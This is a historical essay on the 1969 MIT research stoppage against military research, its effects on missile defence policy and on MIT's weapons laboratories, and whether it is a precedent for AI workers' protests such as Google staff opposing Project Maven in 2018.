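# The March 4, 1969 MIT research stoppage as a precedent for refusal by AI workers

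## What happened at MIT on March 4, 1969

On March 4, 1969, a group of students and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked their colleagues to stop research for one day to discuss the military use of science. Several thousand people came, and groups at dozens of other American universities held similar days. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the stoppage as a precedent for refusing military work, as Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage.

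The protest was a response to the Vietnam War and the planned Sentinel anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, and male students could be drafted to join them. Sentinel was meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Johnson administration had announced it in 1967 as a defence against China, and in early 1969 the new Nixon administration was still deciding whether to build it and in what form.

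MIT was closer to both than most universities were. Antiwar activists put its Defense Department contracts for 1967 at $94.9 million, enough to make it the country's 14th largest contractor for military research. They said $46 million of that paid for classified work, and *Four Professors Cancel Lectures in Protest*, a Harvard Crimson report, gives the same figure. MIT ran two large "special laboratories". Engineers at the Instrumentation Laboratory had developed guidance systems for the Polaris, Poseidon and Titan missiles, while staff at Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly for the Air Force, partly on missile defence.

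### From a sanctuary to a faculty statement

MIT students were known for working hard and taking little part in politics. That began to change in November 1967, when several hundred held a sit-in against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. In autumn 1968 student groups offered sanctuary in the student centre to Mike O'Connor, a soldier absent without leave. Several thousand people came and went over six days, according to Murray Eden, an MIT electrical engineer who helped plan March 4 and wrote its history for the published proceedings, Allen's *March 4* (1970). The authorities seized O'Connor early on November 10.

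That same month, three physics graduate students, Alan Chodos, Joel Feigenbaum and Ira Rubenzahl, wondered over dinner at Feigenbaum's house what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war was over. They soon shortened the idea to a single day. Eden doubted that even the longer stoppage would have had much force. A halt to all basic research might acutely embarrass the government, Eden wrote, but the industries supplying the war would carry on, at least in the short run.

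On November 20 the three took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting professor of physics. Gottfried reworked it into something that "might be acceptable to the more senior faculty", a phrase that EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* quotes. The students had written mostly about Vietnam. As professors joined, they widened the subject, softened the tone, and struck out a sentence suggesting that the signers had lost confidence in the federal government. The published version has one sentence on Vietnam, in which the signers wrote that the government's actions there had "shaken" their confidence.

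The signers of this Faculty Statement made five proposals:

- to keep government policy under continuing examination wherever science and technology mattered to it;
- to turn research away from military technology and toward environmental and social problems;
- to ask students to think hard about these issues before helping to build "destructive weapons systems";
- to oppose the ABM system, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons;
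- to explore how scientists and engineers might organise for political action.

As a first step, they asked colleagues to stop research on March 4. They did not pledge to refuse military work or ask others to refuse it, though the third proposal comes close.

Allen's volume lists 48 sponsors. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), the faculty group that formed around the event and is now a large advocacy organisation, says in the note to its *Founding Document* (1968) that there were 50 first signers, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. Two sponsors, Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum, were computer scientists whose names AI researchers still know.

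Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost and once President Kennedy's science adviser, sympathised with the organisers but disagreed with their plan for a stoppage. He wrote to them on December 6 that continuing study of the arms race would achieve much more than one day off work with little follow-up. They went ahead anyway. They chose March 4 only because it suited both Hans Bethe, the Cornell physicist, and George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard professor who had advised President Eisenhower.

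### Strike or stoppage

By mid-December the students, with a few professors, had formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), with Chodos as chairman. The students wanted faculty involved partly on principle and partly for the prestige. Many of them considered their professors well-meaning but timid liberals, while the professors worried about dividing MIT. In January SACC wrote an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, who had told the press that universities should assist the Defense Department. Most of the faculty planners thought the letter was a distraction and would not commit the other signers to it. SACC collected signatures separately, 182 of them according to its *March Fourth Student Statement*, and the letter ran in The New York Times on January 21.

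The journal Science ran a story headlined "Scientists Plan Research Strike at M.I.T. on March 4" before the organisers had announced anything on campus. A memoir in Inside Higher Ed recalls that some of those involved already felt the word "strike" carried too strong a threat of confrontation. One prominent professor wrote to MIT's president, Howard Johnson, about the danger of splitting the faculty, and urged Bethe to pull out.

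Three of the sponsors, the biologist Boris Magasanik, the chemist John Ross and the physicist Victor Weisskopf, wrote to Science that they did not regard the stoppage as a strike, because they were not acting against MIT as their employer. They meant to put research aside for a day of public discussion. A column in The Washington Post, *Spreading Research Strikes Score on the Wrong Target* (1969), quoted their letter, but it had little effect. The MIT Faculty Council (1969), made up of senior administrators, deans, department heads and laboratory directors, observed in a draft resolution of February 5 that the label "strike" seemed "too colorful to be abandoned".

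SACC was less bothered by the word "strike" and used it in the European sense, meaning a brief show of discontent that would not halt production. In their own statement, the students asked scientists to withhold a day's work even if it had great social value, because the protest was against the whole context in which they worked. The students saw withholding work as the protest itself, while the professors saw the stoppage as a way to make time for discussion.

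On January 24, the Boston Globe ran a story that some signers thought distorted their purposes. The joint steering committee then left the Faculty Statement unchanged but divided the sponsorship, so that SACC would run the students' sessions and UCS the faculty's. Dates for the founding of UCS therefore vary between December 1968, when the signers wrote the statement and first met, and early 1969, when they took a separate name. According to Eden, the two groups got along better once they stopped pretending to be one.

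In early February the UCS steering committee held several "truce" meetings with administrators and professors who disliked the stoppage. They suggested an official MIT convocation, which would have made the day a holiday and the question of a strike moot, in exchange for a more neutral programme. The committee realised rather late that it was bargaining for signers who had not authorised it to do so, and that it had not consulted the students who had proposed the stoppage. The talks ended without a deal. A later review in Science, carried by the history site Bunk, says instead that UCS made the strike less confrontational by persuading the administration to endorse a day of reflection. The account by Eden, who was in the meetings, deserves more weight on this point. MIT's leaders accepted the organisers' assurance that they were not acting against the Institute and let the day go ahead, but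 did not adopt it as their own.

### The case against stopping work

On February 21, eighteen MIT professors, among them the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, published a dissent. Their *Public Statement* (Abkowitz, Bloomfield et al., 1969) endorsed the purpose of the meetings and disclaimed any boycott. The professors objected to the stoppage for three reasons. It looked like a protest that had prejudged the questions to be discussed. It encouraged people to infer that MIT's research was antisocial, when the overwhelming majority of it, they said, was either pure science or work on problems like pollution control and medical technology. It also misrepresented how research works, since nobody can turn it on and off "like a faucet".

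The first objection was fair, if limited, since the Faculty Statement declared "determined opposition" to the ABM before anyone had debated it. The second did not take account of what the students had written, though a newspaper reader could easily have drawn the same inference. The two sides disagreed less on the third than they seemed to. Eden agreed that research goes on in the head at all hours and is a way of life for many scientists, which is why giving up a day of it could count as a sacrifice. Both camps suggested that they had wide faculty support, but nobody knew whether either did, because UCS had shelved a plan to canvass the professors.

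The Washington Post column of March 1 was probably by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who wrote regularly on science for the paper. The columnist argued that the anger behind the strike was not really about the government's science policy, which for all its faults was the most enlightened the world had seen. The columnist also argued that researchers who wanted to work for peace would not find it impossibly hard to get money. The columnist preferred to work a little harder on March 4, and admitted that such a vow would attract few headlines.

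The trade press was also divided. Chemical and Engineering News called a symbolic strike "probably a good idea" but warned that scientists who withdrew from defence work at once could do great harm. Industrial Research blamed "Extremist Elements" and warned that demonstrations could hurt federal funding, especially for basic research.

### The talks of March 3 and 4

The programme began on the evening of March 3 with a panel on the responsibilities of intellectuals, and the organisers added a session on Saturday, March 8, for people who objected to missing work.

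The linguist Noam Chomsky made the plainest call for refusal. He told the audience that scientists whom the government asked to build the ABM "need not do so" and could organise others to refuse with them. He expected the effort to attract few allies and to meet repression if it began to succeed.

William McMillan, a chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the RAND Corporation, had volunteered to speak for the other side. He had just spent over two years in Vietnam as science adviser to the American commanders. He argued that, with a handful of exceptions, academics had contributed nothing to ending the war or had made it worse. He saw many useful problems they could work on, such as detecting mines and booby traps, which caused over 30 percent of allied casualties and killed civilians by the busload, or finding rockets before anyone fired them at cities. In his view, scientists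 who stayed away from such defensive work on principle left soldiers and villagers to suffer the consequences. He also thought that officials with access to intelligence were better placed than professors to judge a system like the ABM.

Weisskopf wanted some scientists to work "inside" as advisers who sit with generals and others to protest as "outside" critics. He expected the two groups to distrust each other but thought they needed each other, because officials listen to an adviser more readily when the public is restless. He would not say how far a scientist should go in weapons work, except that no one should build weapons merely because the technical problem was interesting.

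On Tuesday the speakers turned to practice. Ronald Probstein, a mechanical engineer, described how the professors in MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had moved from research on missile re-entry to work on smog, desalination and the flow of fluids in the body. Three years earlier, defence sponsors had provided the laboratory's entire budget. They now provided about 35 percent, and the total had doubled to roughly $600,000 a year. Probstein's account is the best evidence in Allen's transcripts that conversion, the shift of a laboratory from military to civilian work, was possible. But the laboratory was a small university group that did no classified research, and Probstein had a long list of agencies and companies that had rejected its proposals.

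People at Lincoln Laboratory who were organising for March 4 had found staff too frightened to attend, or even to pass round a leaflet. Eric Mann, an organiser for the radical group Students for a Democratic Society, said that people lost their civil liberties at work, and that scientists who acted on their convictions should expect to lose their jobs. Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist, advised against treating every issue as a moral crusade, because crusades leave no room for compromise. He said that anyone who did not plan to rebel outright had to choose which issues were worth the work.

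In the afternoon SACC demanded that MIT give no academic credit for classified research, abolish its officer-training programme and phase out war-related work. Rubenzahl stressed that the students wanted MIT to keep the special laboratories and take responsibility for what went on inside them. When asked to define war research, he said it meant anything classified. A member of the audience pointed out that if one person simply opts out, or even a few organised people do, others can take their places.

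That evening Bethe explained why missile defence would fail. Sentinel's long-range interceptor had to strike above the atmosphere, where radar cannot distinguish a warhead from a balloon weighing about a pound. A nuclear explosion at the right height could also blind the radar for some ten minutes, about as long as a missile takes to reach its target after it is first detected. An attacker could cancel out the defence for a quarter of its cost. If the defence did look effective, the other side would build more missiles to be safe, and both countries would be in greater danger.

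Someone then asked whether scientists should act on the use of their research as well as speak about it. Bethe did not think they should. He said scientists owed the public the facts and their honest opinion, but "in a democracy it is not up to the scientist to decide". Although Bethe was the most eminent critic of the ABM on the programme, he was closer to McMillan than to Chomsky on who should make the final decision.

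### Who took part

*Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (1969), a report in the magazine Physics Today, put attendance at MIT's Kresge Auditorium at several thousand over the day. The Michigan Daily estimated attendance at about half of MIT's 7,400 students. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who stopped work, and MIT's public relations office announced that research was going on at "close to normal level". One man in the SACC session complained that very few working scientists had come.

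Other campuses also took part. Physics Today's reporter counted 40 or more, among them Columbia, Caltech, Wisconsin and Berkeley, while Bube (1969), in a Stanford report titled *March Fourth Convocation*, put the number above 50. What people did varied considerably by campus. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T*, few researchers at Harvard, two miles away, planned to join, and some scientists there balked at the words "protest" and "strike".

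The Physics Today report describes one organised counter-demonstration, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The physicist Jack Uretsky and a new Federation of Responsible Scientists held a 16-hour work-in to make up for the research that others were missing. About 80 of the laboratory's 1,200 scientists worked double shifts.

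## What the stoppage changed at MIT and beyond

Most MIT laboratories worked through March 4, so the case for the stoppage depends on what happened afterwards. Its admirers say it gave scientists a lasting public voice. They point out that the professors who sponsored the day of talks went on to build a permanent organisation, and that President Nixon dropped the plan to defend American cities with missiles ten days after the talks. Sceptics reply that MIT lost nothing by permitting a day of speeches, and that it changed its policy on weapons research only when students threatened to shut its laboratories. The order of events weakens both accounts.

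### From a day's sponsor to a permanent organisation

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had roughly 300 members in March 1969, about a third of them at MIT, according to the historian Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011). It published its first paper, on anti-ballistic missiles, around the day of the stoppage. A group led by David Baltimore, a biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote a second paper on chemical and biological weapons. The physicist David Wright, a longtime UCS staff member, recounts in the organization's *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019) that people then went back to their classes and the work wound down.

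Chodos, who handled SACC's dealings with the press, had expected UCS to fade while SACC carried on student activism, but UCS outlasted it. In Inside Higher Ed, Chodos attributes this to SACC's members graduating and moving away, while UCS had Gottfried and the MIT physicist Henry Kendall to lead it. By late spring Chodos was back at Cornell, finishing a thesis that had made almost no progress all year. According to Mental Floss, records of SACC seem to stop in 1969, but it was still organising against the war at MIT in 1970. By then MIT was about to settle the future of the special laboratories, which had been SACC's main cause.

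The professors had permanent posts, and Kendall found them a new subject after people warned him about weaknesses in the safety systems of nuclear power plants. He and two colleagues did the technical work, advised members of Congress and held press conferences. UCS grew on this issue through the 1970s, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 brought it a much larger audience. Wright also credits an early decision to pair analysts with people who knew how to reach the press and Congress. By 2009, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009), UCS had 80,000 members, 130 staff and a budget of almost $20 million. In 2025 it took in $55.5 million.

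March 4 therefore left a lasting organization in UCS, though UCS works by publishing and lobbying and seldom asks scientists to withhold their labour. The stoppage brought new people into a kind of work that scientists were already doing. Veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project had founded the Federation of American Scientists in the 1940s. In its newsletter in early 1969, the federation asked whether it had grown "fat and lazy", since it had about ten times as much money in the bank as in its first decade and was doing less.

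The students' original idea came back in 1984, when Wright and other graduate students at Cornell organised a boycott of research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Scientists and engineers across the country pledged not to seek or accept the money. Wright thought this was easier because Kendall and Gottfried had already made it respectable for scientists to take strong stands. The Harvard Crimson's *150 Protest Military Research at MIT* reported in 1986 that more than 550 people at MIT had signed such a pledge.

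### Missile defence after March 4

On March 14, 1969, Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system, soon named Safeguard, designed mainly to protect American missiles instead of cities. The administration had already suspended work on Sentinel in early February, a month before the stoppage, so the stoppage is hard to credit for the change. Residents near the planned sites had been organising since the autumn. The army had found no organised opposition in Reading, a town outside Boston, when it checked newspaper reports and letters to Congress. That had changed by the public meeting of January 29, according to the U.S. Army's *Today in Space and Missile Defense History*. Residents near the sites resented losing good land and feared that the missiles were unsafe. Time's *The ABM* reported that they also thought a missile base would make their town a target.

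Scientists did much to stir up this opposition. Wright says that physicists in Boston, Chicago and Seattle drew so much attention to the city sites that they effectively killed the proposal. Time's *Shelving the Safeguard* spreads the credit more widely, among "mothers, scholars and other citizens". That seems fairer, since people marched against the base in the suburbs, and Bethe's point about decoys would have applied equally to one in an empty desert. In either case, the campaign was well under way before anyone at MIT stopped work.

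The Federation of American Scientists (1969) came out against Safeguard on March 20, but the program survived in August, when an amendment to stop it failed on a tied Senate vote. The ABM Treaty of 1972 then limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. The United States finished a single site, in North Dakota, and took it out of service in February 1976. Bethe had argued at MIT that defences would drive both sides to build more missiles, and the treaty rested on much the same reasoning. Supporters of Safeguard claimed the treaty as their success, because the system had given Nixon something to bargain away.

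Scientists who opposed Nixon's projects lost some of their influence inside government. The administration offered Franklin Long, a Cornell vice-president, the directorship of the National Science Foundation and then withdrew the offer, partly because he opposed the ABM, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1969). Nixon admitted the essentials of the story in April 1969. The physicist Sidney Drell, who had served on a committee that reviewed Safeguard, complained that the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, had credited the committee with recommendations it never made. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on government science advice, uses the case to show how officials misrepresented confidential advice in public. Bridger describes the advisers who spoke out against Nixon's projects as persuasive, and says that he responded by dismantling the whole system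 of presidential science advice. Weisskopf had hoped on March 3 that inside advisers and outside critics would strengthen each other, but the advisers lost their place in the White House under Nixon, even as the critics gained a permanent organisation.

### The special laboratories

MIT's decision to give up the Instrumentation Laboratory is the best evidence for sceptics of the stoppage's influence. Bunk's review *Speaking Truth to Power* (Science, 2019) cautions against inferring that March 4 caused the decision. According to the review, administrators seriously considered forcing the laboratory off campus only after students began trying to storm the building later that spring.

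*Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, gives a calmer account of that spring. In its telling, students planned a march on the laboratory for April 15, but the director, Charles Stark Draper, met them outside with a colleague and took some of them to lunch, and the march turned into an open-air discussion. On April 21 SACC asked Johnson, MIT's president, for a moratorium on all weapons research. Johnson refused and appointed a review panel under William Pounds, dean of MIT's business school.

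The panel had 22 members, including radical and conservative students, professors, alumni and laboratory staff. In *William F. Pounds* (2009), an MIT interview, Pounds recalled that they met all day for 36 days and that Chomsky flew back and forth from lectures in Oxford. They spent many days on whether a university should do practical work at all, and even debated whether it should run a medical school. Pounds got them to agree that MIT should keep both laboratories by not asking them to agree on why. Some thought the work served the country, while others thought it evil but expected it to continue elsewhere "under the cover of darkness" and with less supervision.

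All the panel's members judged the Poseidon missile improper for a university laboratory, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, but they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members saw a use for these in travel between cities, while Chomsky expected governments to use them mainly against insurgents. The panel recommended a mild form of conversion: a better balance of military and civilian research, less secrecy, and a standing committee to advise Johnson on reducing weapons work.

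In October the executive committee of MIT's governing board went further and ruled that MIT should take on no new obligations to design or develop weapons for operational use, though it could still advance technology that had defence applications. Draper lost his post as director. He asked why MIT should "tear down what we've already built up", according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). He later told The New York Times that MIT had fired him. On October 22 more than 95 percent of the faculty voted to keep both laboratories provisionally while they looked for civilian money. Johnson warned that MIT might have to cut its ties if it could not find the money, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969).

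Very little money was available for converting the Instrumentation Laboratory to civilian research. The Pentagon paid the laboratory about $27 million a year, half its budget, while the Ford Foundation was about to offer $1 million for conversion. Charles Miller, the civil engineer whom MIT had chosen to replace Draper, told Johnson in a private memo that MIT's main centre for civilian research was itself $500,000 short. He warned against giving "a misleading illusion of 'converting' the I-lab". The November Action Coalition (NAC), an alliance of about 25 radical groups in the Boston area, released the memo on October 28, and one of its leaders admitted that the memo had come from Johnson's office. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that Miller insisted he still believed in conversion. The Instrumentation Laboratory needed some ninety times the roughly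 $600,000 a year that Probstein's laboratory, the success story of March 4, had needed.

### The November actions

NAC had planned five days of protest for early November. On Tuesday, November 4, about 700 marchers joined SACC outside Johnson's office and voted not to occupy it, according to The Harvard Crimson. At seven the next morning, 375 people linked arms around the entrances to a laboratory building where engineers were working on guidance for MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that let one missile strike several targets. Jerome Lettvin, a professor who had come to prevent bloodshed, tearfully told the pickets that they had already won by closing the building, but they went on chanting. Between 200 and 300 police officers cleared the street in half an hour. *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (Sternhell, 1969) reported one arrest and fifteen minor injuries. NAC held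 a sit-in at the administrative offices on Thursday, and MIT said the laboratories stayed open.

The picket held up one building for less than three hours and came after the October ruling, so it cannot have caused that ruling, though the threat of it may have helped. Activists had been planning the protest since the summer. In *November Actions film screening, November 5, Rm 6-120, 7-9 pm*, Douglas (2019), a curator at the MIT Museum, writes that MIT officials had also watched the police club and arrest students at Harvard in April and were anxious to avoid the same scenes. Douglas traces the November protests to the activism of that spring, and to March 4 above all. SACC, which organised half of the March programme, also made the demand that led Johnson to appoint the Pounds panel. March 4 therefore contributed to the outcome indirectly.

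Stanford offers better evidence that disruption works. Students there occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days in April 1969. Less than a week after they left, the faculty senate effectively banned classified research on campus. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, says the sit-in gave the faculty's debate new urgency. About 25 of the researchers then moved to the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory the university owned, and took $800,000 in contracts with them. The trustees divested the institute too, with no restrictions on its military work.

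### Divestment and what became of the work

At MIT a standing committee under the chemist John Sheehan began to check each laboratory proposal against the October ruling. The committee's doubts delayed a proposal to build a guidance system for the Navy's new Trident I missile, a job that the Instrumentation Laboratory's leaders thought their future depended on. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would divest the laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. The decision "rested heavily" on the October ruling, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. The immediate cause was that the laboratory could not follow the ruling without giving up its main line of work, and nobody was offering enough money for a different one. SACC and the panel had both asked MIT to keep the laboratory and change what it did.

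MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory because its research was "not so close to the hardware", in the words of Albert Hill, the vice-president for research. Yet the Defense Department provided 98 percent of Lincoln's funding. Its staff studied how to tell warheads from decoys for missile defence. They had also developed radar that could detect people moving under foliage and, according to press reports, had demonstrated it in Vietnam. MIT parted with a laboratory that did half its work for civilian sponsors and kept one with closer links to the war and the ABM, the two main targets of March 4. It based the decision on how close a project was to a finished weapon, regardless of the weapon's purpose. The radical paper The Old Mole made this complaint in a November 1969 article, which *Why Smash MIT?* (Knight, 2018) reprints.

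Draper Laboratory continued to design missile guidance. The Navy gave it the Trident I job in 1971, while MIT still owned it, and the missile entered service in 1979. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company on July 1, 1973. It also designed guidance for the Air Force's ten-warhead MX missile and, from 1983, for Trident II. Morgan and colleagues list advantages of leaving MIT, such as quicker decisions and the freedom to charge a fee on contracts. They name Foster, the Pentagon official Drell had complained about, as the key government figure who helped the separation succeed. Pounds thought that things had gone on "almost just the same". A third of the laboratory's directors still had MIT affiliations in 1979, and more than 300 MIT students worked or studied there in a year, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*.

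MIT stopped owning a laboratory that designed nuclear missile guidance, which was a real change for people who objected to the university's part in that work. But this did not reduce the amount of such work, just as Project Maven later continued with other contractors. Bridger finds that when elite universities gave up their weapons laboratories, defence research grew at less prestigious universities and private firms. Defence research also grew again on MIT's campus, where protest organisers in 1986 put the Pentagon's research spending at $38.5 million for the previous year, up from $15.2 million in 1979.

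### The people who built the weapons

The Instrumentation Laboratory employed about 1,900 people in 1968, a third of them engineers and scientists, and all of its employees needed security clearances. Few people in such jobs had stopped work on March 4. Physics supplied the most signatures of any MIT department for SACC's letter to DuBridge, and the trade paper Electronic News reported little sign that the physicists' activism was spreading to engineering or the electronics industry.

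Many laboratory employees saw the campaign as an attack on them. Draper called the Pounds panel an "inquisition", and Miller's memo mentions "very serious pressure and morale problems". On the morning of the November picket, employees stood across the street waiting for the police to clear the entrance. Three tried to push through on their own, and the pickets shoved them back. At the Stanford Research Institute, a poll of employees found little sympathy for any limits on contracts and considerable support for leaving the university.

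Their hostility is understandable. SACC wanted to convert the laboratories and keep the jobs, but it had no money to pay for conversion, and NAC's pickets wanted the missile work stopped at once. Engineers who joined either campaign would have risked their livelihoods on someone else's promise. These engineers could have delayed Poseidon by refusing to work on it, which a one-day stoppage by physicists could not do, but there is little sign that the protesters won many of them over. Relations were easier by 1980, when a small group called Ailanthus protested at Draper's entrance every Monday. The Harvard Crimson reported that some employees thanked the protesters.

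## Project Maven and the case for 1969 as a precedent

Few weapons engineers joined the protests at MIT, but the objectors at Google in 2018 worked for the contractor itself, some on the AI teams whose skills the Pentagon wanted to buy.

### The campaign inside Google

Google signed its contract for Project Maven in September 2017. According to Ben Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, managers tried to keep it quiet because they expected a row over anything linking machine learning to weapons. Tarnoff is a writer who has been involved since 2016 with the Tech Workers Coalition, which helps technology employees organise. He interviewed one of the campaign's leaders, who used the pseudonym Kim and whose account is detailed but partisan.

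Kim told Tarnoff that at least a dozen teams knew about the contract by January 2018. Employees from several parts of the company, including the AI laboratories Google Brain and DeepMind, took their objections to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to human resources and ethics compliance staff, who dismissed them. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that it was strictly for "non-offensive purposes", and many employees challenged her in the comments.

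In early 2018 nine Google cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts. The labour-law blog OnLabor traces the larger protests back to this refusal. The refusal was the closest anyone at Google came that spring to a research strike, because the wider campaign relied on persuasion and embarrassment.

In February employees began circulating an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". About a hundred people signed on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a company meeting an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid such work, and asked what voice staff had besides the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being able to ask was the voice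 she had, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim conceded this was true, but said almost everyone who heard it thought Brin was out of touch. More than 1,500 people signed the letter that day and the next.

Published signature totals for the letter vary, probably because the writers relied on counts from different days. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) gives 3,000 in April 2018, while the Software Ethics Casebook gives nearly 4,000 for the same month. Tarnoff put the total at nearly 5,000 after the campaign ended in June, and in August The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* reported more than 4,000.

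Employees set up their own small groups to keep up the pressure. One tracked resignations, another made sure that somebody asked about Maven at every company meeting, and a third made jokes about Maven that managers began using to measure discontent. In April the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition for workers at other companies, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. In May three academics, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, wrote a letter of support that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published. The scholars who signed it included Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral work. About a dozen employees resigned that month, according to press reports, though Tarnoff writes of "dozens" over the whole campaign.

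Managers responded with three two-hour meetings open to any employee, one for each group of time zones. By then many staff no longer believed what managers told them about the contract. Managers had described it as a one-off job worth $9 million. On April 12 the news site Defense One reported that Pentagon officials saw the contract as a pilot for further work, and that Google hoped it would help win a $10 billion military cloud contract called JEDI. Kim said staff also learned that managers privately expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year.

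On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not seek another contract when this one expired. The organisers were astonished, and some had already begun to lose heart. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, says that employee protests "halted" Google's Maven contracts. That slightly overstates the result, because Google could continue working on Maven until March 2019, and Kim wanted it to cancel immediately.

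Google published its AI Principles later in June. They ruled out using its AI in weapons or in surveillance that broke international norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, and the company could still do other military work. The principles had some effect that autumn, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI. A company spokesperson said Google could not be sure the work would fit its principles and also lacked some of the required clearances, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

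### Who compares AI workers with the Vietnam-era protesters

Explicit uses of March 4 as a precedent for AI workers are hard to find. The closest comes from MIT and concerns a university. Ghachem (2024), in *Remarks at May 17, 2024 MIT Special Faculty Meeting*, quoted a 1969 statement in which SACC summarised its opponents' argument that political tests for research would violate academic freedom and destroy the university's neutrality. Ghachem, an MIT professor, said that replacing SACC's name with that of the students then protesting against the war in Gaza would show how little the debate had moved. Chodos, the former SACC chairman, was more struck by the differences. Around the fiftieth anniversary, he told the radio producer Elsa Partan that scientists had once been complicit with the government and were now estranged from it. He still drew the general lesson that scientists should not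 withdraw into their laboratories.

People who compare today's technology workers with those of the Vietnam era usually point to groups other than the organisers of the March 4 stoppage. The Mozilla Foundation's timeline of technology workers' organising leaves out March 4 and begins in 1969 with Science for the People, a group of scientists and technology workers who opposed military research, and Computer People for Peace, a group of programmers in New York. Joan Greenbaum, a founder of Computer People for Peace, dates the group to 1968 and sees "remarkable similarities" between its concerns and those of technology workers now.

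Its members worked in the industry and aimed their protests at companies. In May 1970 they went to a computer conference in Atlantic City with leaflets about Honeywell's war work, which made up 34 percent of its sales, and black balloons printed with "Honeywell Kills". Police escorted them off the main floor. That September they joined activists from Stanford who wanted computer workers to pledge not to work for firms with military contracts. In 2018 more than 100 engineering students, at Stanford and elsewhere, signed a very similar pledge to avoid companies that would not reject the military use of their technology. The 2018 pledge comes closest to directly repeating a Vietnam-era tactic, though the students may not have known about the earlier one.

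Others cite precedents from outside MIT. Gabi Schubiner, an organiser of the campaign against Google's and Amazon's contracts with Israel, told Sarah Lazare that many technology workers see themselves in the tradition of the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. Lazare recounts in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that Black employees at Polaroid discovered in 1970 that South Africa was using the company's equipment to make apartheid passbooks. They called a boycott, and Polaroid left South Africa in 1977. In *Lessons from the Long Sixties for Organizing in Tech*, Andrews and Upadhya look mainly to the French and Italian technicians who joined mass strikes in 1968 and 1969. At the Google walkout over sexual harassment in November 2018, a speaker invoked the San Francisco dockers of 1934.

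The people at Google were in open dispute with their employer, while the March 4 professors were not acting against theirs, so the Polaroid workers offer a closer model. In 2026 a British union described plans by DeepMind staff for "research strikes", in which they would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant (Fortune, 2026). The phrase matches the 1969 Science headline, but that may be a coincidence.

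### The argument from leverage

The case for treating 1969 as a precedent therefore has to be assembled from what these writers say about technical workers in general. It has four premises:

- Military technology depends on experts who are in short supply.
- An employer cannot easily replace those experts if they refuse together.
- Their public dissent carries weight that other people's does not.
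- The organisations they form while protesting outlast the protest.

The evidence that researchers were scarce is much stronger for 2018 than for 1969. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said there were not enough AI researchers "to go around" and that they should therefore "vote with their feet". Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, opens his paper with the remark and cites salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little or no industry experience. In 1969 a writer for the Alicia Patterson Foundation argued that an interruption to basic research "at least grazes the jugular" of a nation. But the Science Action Coordinating Committee complained in its statement for March 4 that graduate students were finding it harder to get university research posts, and that many had to take military work instead. Those students would have had little leverage in withholding their labour.

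A shortage of workers can also end. Greenbaum recalls that programmers began losing their jobs in the recession of the early 1970s, just as her group was trying to start a national union. The FBI watched and harassed the organisers, and some of them could not find work for several years. Andrews and Upadhya describe a New York committee for a computer union that gave up after about a year, and a later union drive in Silicon Valley that collapsed when the company campaigned against it.

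How hard experts are to replace depends on how many refuse and what the employer needs from them. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Christian Science Monitor that Google could not simply replace its engineers, as a company might with cafeteria staff. Tarnoff adds that managers at such firms dread low morale, because unhappy engineers work less well and leave more readily. Staff could therefore put pressure on Google without stopping work. This is the best explanation of how a petition could succeed when a one-day stoppage at MIT had done the university no harm. It remains an inference, since Google's managers have not explained how they weighed the resignations against the bad publicity or the lost business.

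The better evidence from the Vietnam era comes from France. Andrews and Upadhya relate that during the general strike of May 1968, government technicians cut communications between the interior ministry and police headquarters. But about ten million other people were on strike with them.

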